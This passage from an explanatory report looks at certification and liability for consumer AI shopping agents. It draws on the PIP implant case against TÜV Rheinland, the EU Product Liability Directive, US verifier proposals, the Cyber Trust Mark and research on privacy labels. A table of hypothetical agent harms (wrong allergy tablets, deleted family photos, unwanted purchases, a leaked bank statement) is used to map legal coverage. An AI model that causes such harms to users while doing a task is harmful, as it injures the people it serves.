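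The breast-implant litigation against TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, shows how uncertain claims against a certifier can be. The French manufacturer PIP secretly filled implants with industrial silicone, and several hundred thousand women received them. TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, which PIP needed to sell the implants in Europe. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. It didn't test the implants or examine the business records that might have revealed that PIP was buying industrial silicone. After PIP went bankrupt, women seeking compensation had a strong reason to sue the certifier.

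In 2017, in a case brought by a German patient, the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected the patient's claim. A Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The EU has since required surprise audits of medical device makers.

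An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier could be in a similar position to TÜV Rheinland, having checked the management system but not the product. If the shopping agent's maker secretly switched to a cheaper model and went bankrupt after a leak, users might have only the certifier left to sue. Their chances of compensation would then depend heavily on the certifier's terms, its insurance and the country involved.

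Europeans will also have stronger claims against makers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly includes software. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, such as the agent's logs, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. The maker can also be liable for a defect it introduced in an update.

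However, the directive covers only some of the harm an agent can do:

| What the shopping agent does | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Orders the wrong allergy tablets, and the user becomes ill | Covers the injury if a defect caused it |
| Deletes 12 years of family photos | Covers the loss of personal data |
| Spends $190 on unwanted filters | Doesn't cover purely financial loss |
| Leaks a bank statement | Doesn't cover a privacy breach by itself |

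Users might still have claims under contract, consumer or data protection law. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so someone with a home-built agent might have no maker to sue. It doesn't list certifiers among the businesses liable for a defective product. But a prominent "certified safe" badge might help an injured user's case against the maker, because judges consider how a product was presented when deciding how much safety people could expect.

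Some American proposals would use certification to reduce makers' liability instead. Fathom, which promotes licensed private verifiers for AI, suggests that states could let verifiers give approved companies some protection from lawsuits. This would encourage companies to seek approval, and verifiers could lose their licenses if they didn't remain independent of the industry. But if a verifier wrongly approved an agent, users it harmed could lose part of their right to compensation. Individuals also can't sue under SB 315, according to Wilson Sonsini.

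### What buyers take from a label

The US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for internet-connected home devices such as cameras and baby monitors, is probably the closest American precedent for a consumer agent label. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules for the label in March 2024. Accredited laboratories would test each product, and private administrators would decide whether it could carry the mark. A code next to the mark would link to a web page with details such as how long the maker would supply security updates. A web page would suit an agent well because the certifier could update it the same day the agent changed.

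The White House launched the program in January 2025, with UL Solutions, the company behind the UL mark, as lead administrator. The FCC later investigated the company's ties to China, and UL Solutions withdrew in December 2025. The program had divided the work sensibly between government, administrators and laboratories, but 21 months after the FCC adopted the rules, no products carried the program's mark.

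Buyers respond to labels. Edelman cites research in which online merchants with a seal could charge more without losing customers. A bad label is therefore worse than a useless one, because people may pay extra for a product that is more likely to harm them.

More detailed labels can help shoppers recognize risk. Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2021) tested descriptions of privacy and security features on 1,371 people. Participants generally recognized which features made a device riskier, such as the sale of their data. But their willingness to buy didn't always match the risk they perceived, partly because some protections seemed inconvenient. Shoppers might understand that an agent without an approval step is riskier and still prefer it.

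Labels can also confuse the people they are meant for. Zhang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 iPhone users about the privacy labels in Apple's App Store. They struggled with unfamiliar terms and a confusing layout, and the labels weren't connected to the settings that control what an app can access. The sample was small, but agents have more settings and connected accounts for a label to explain.

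A certifier could test its label before using it by showing it to 500 people and asking whether the certificate covers a skill they install or a mailbox they connect after buying the agent. If 300 wrongly said yes, the label would be misleading even if every word on it were true.
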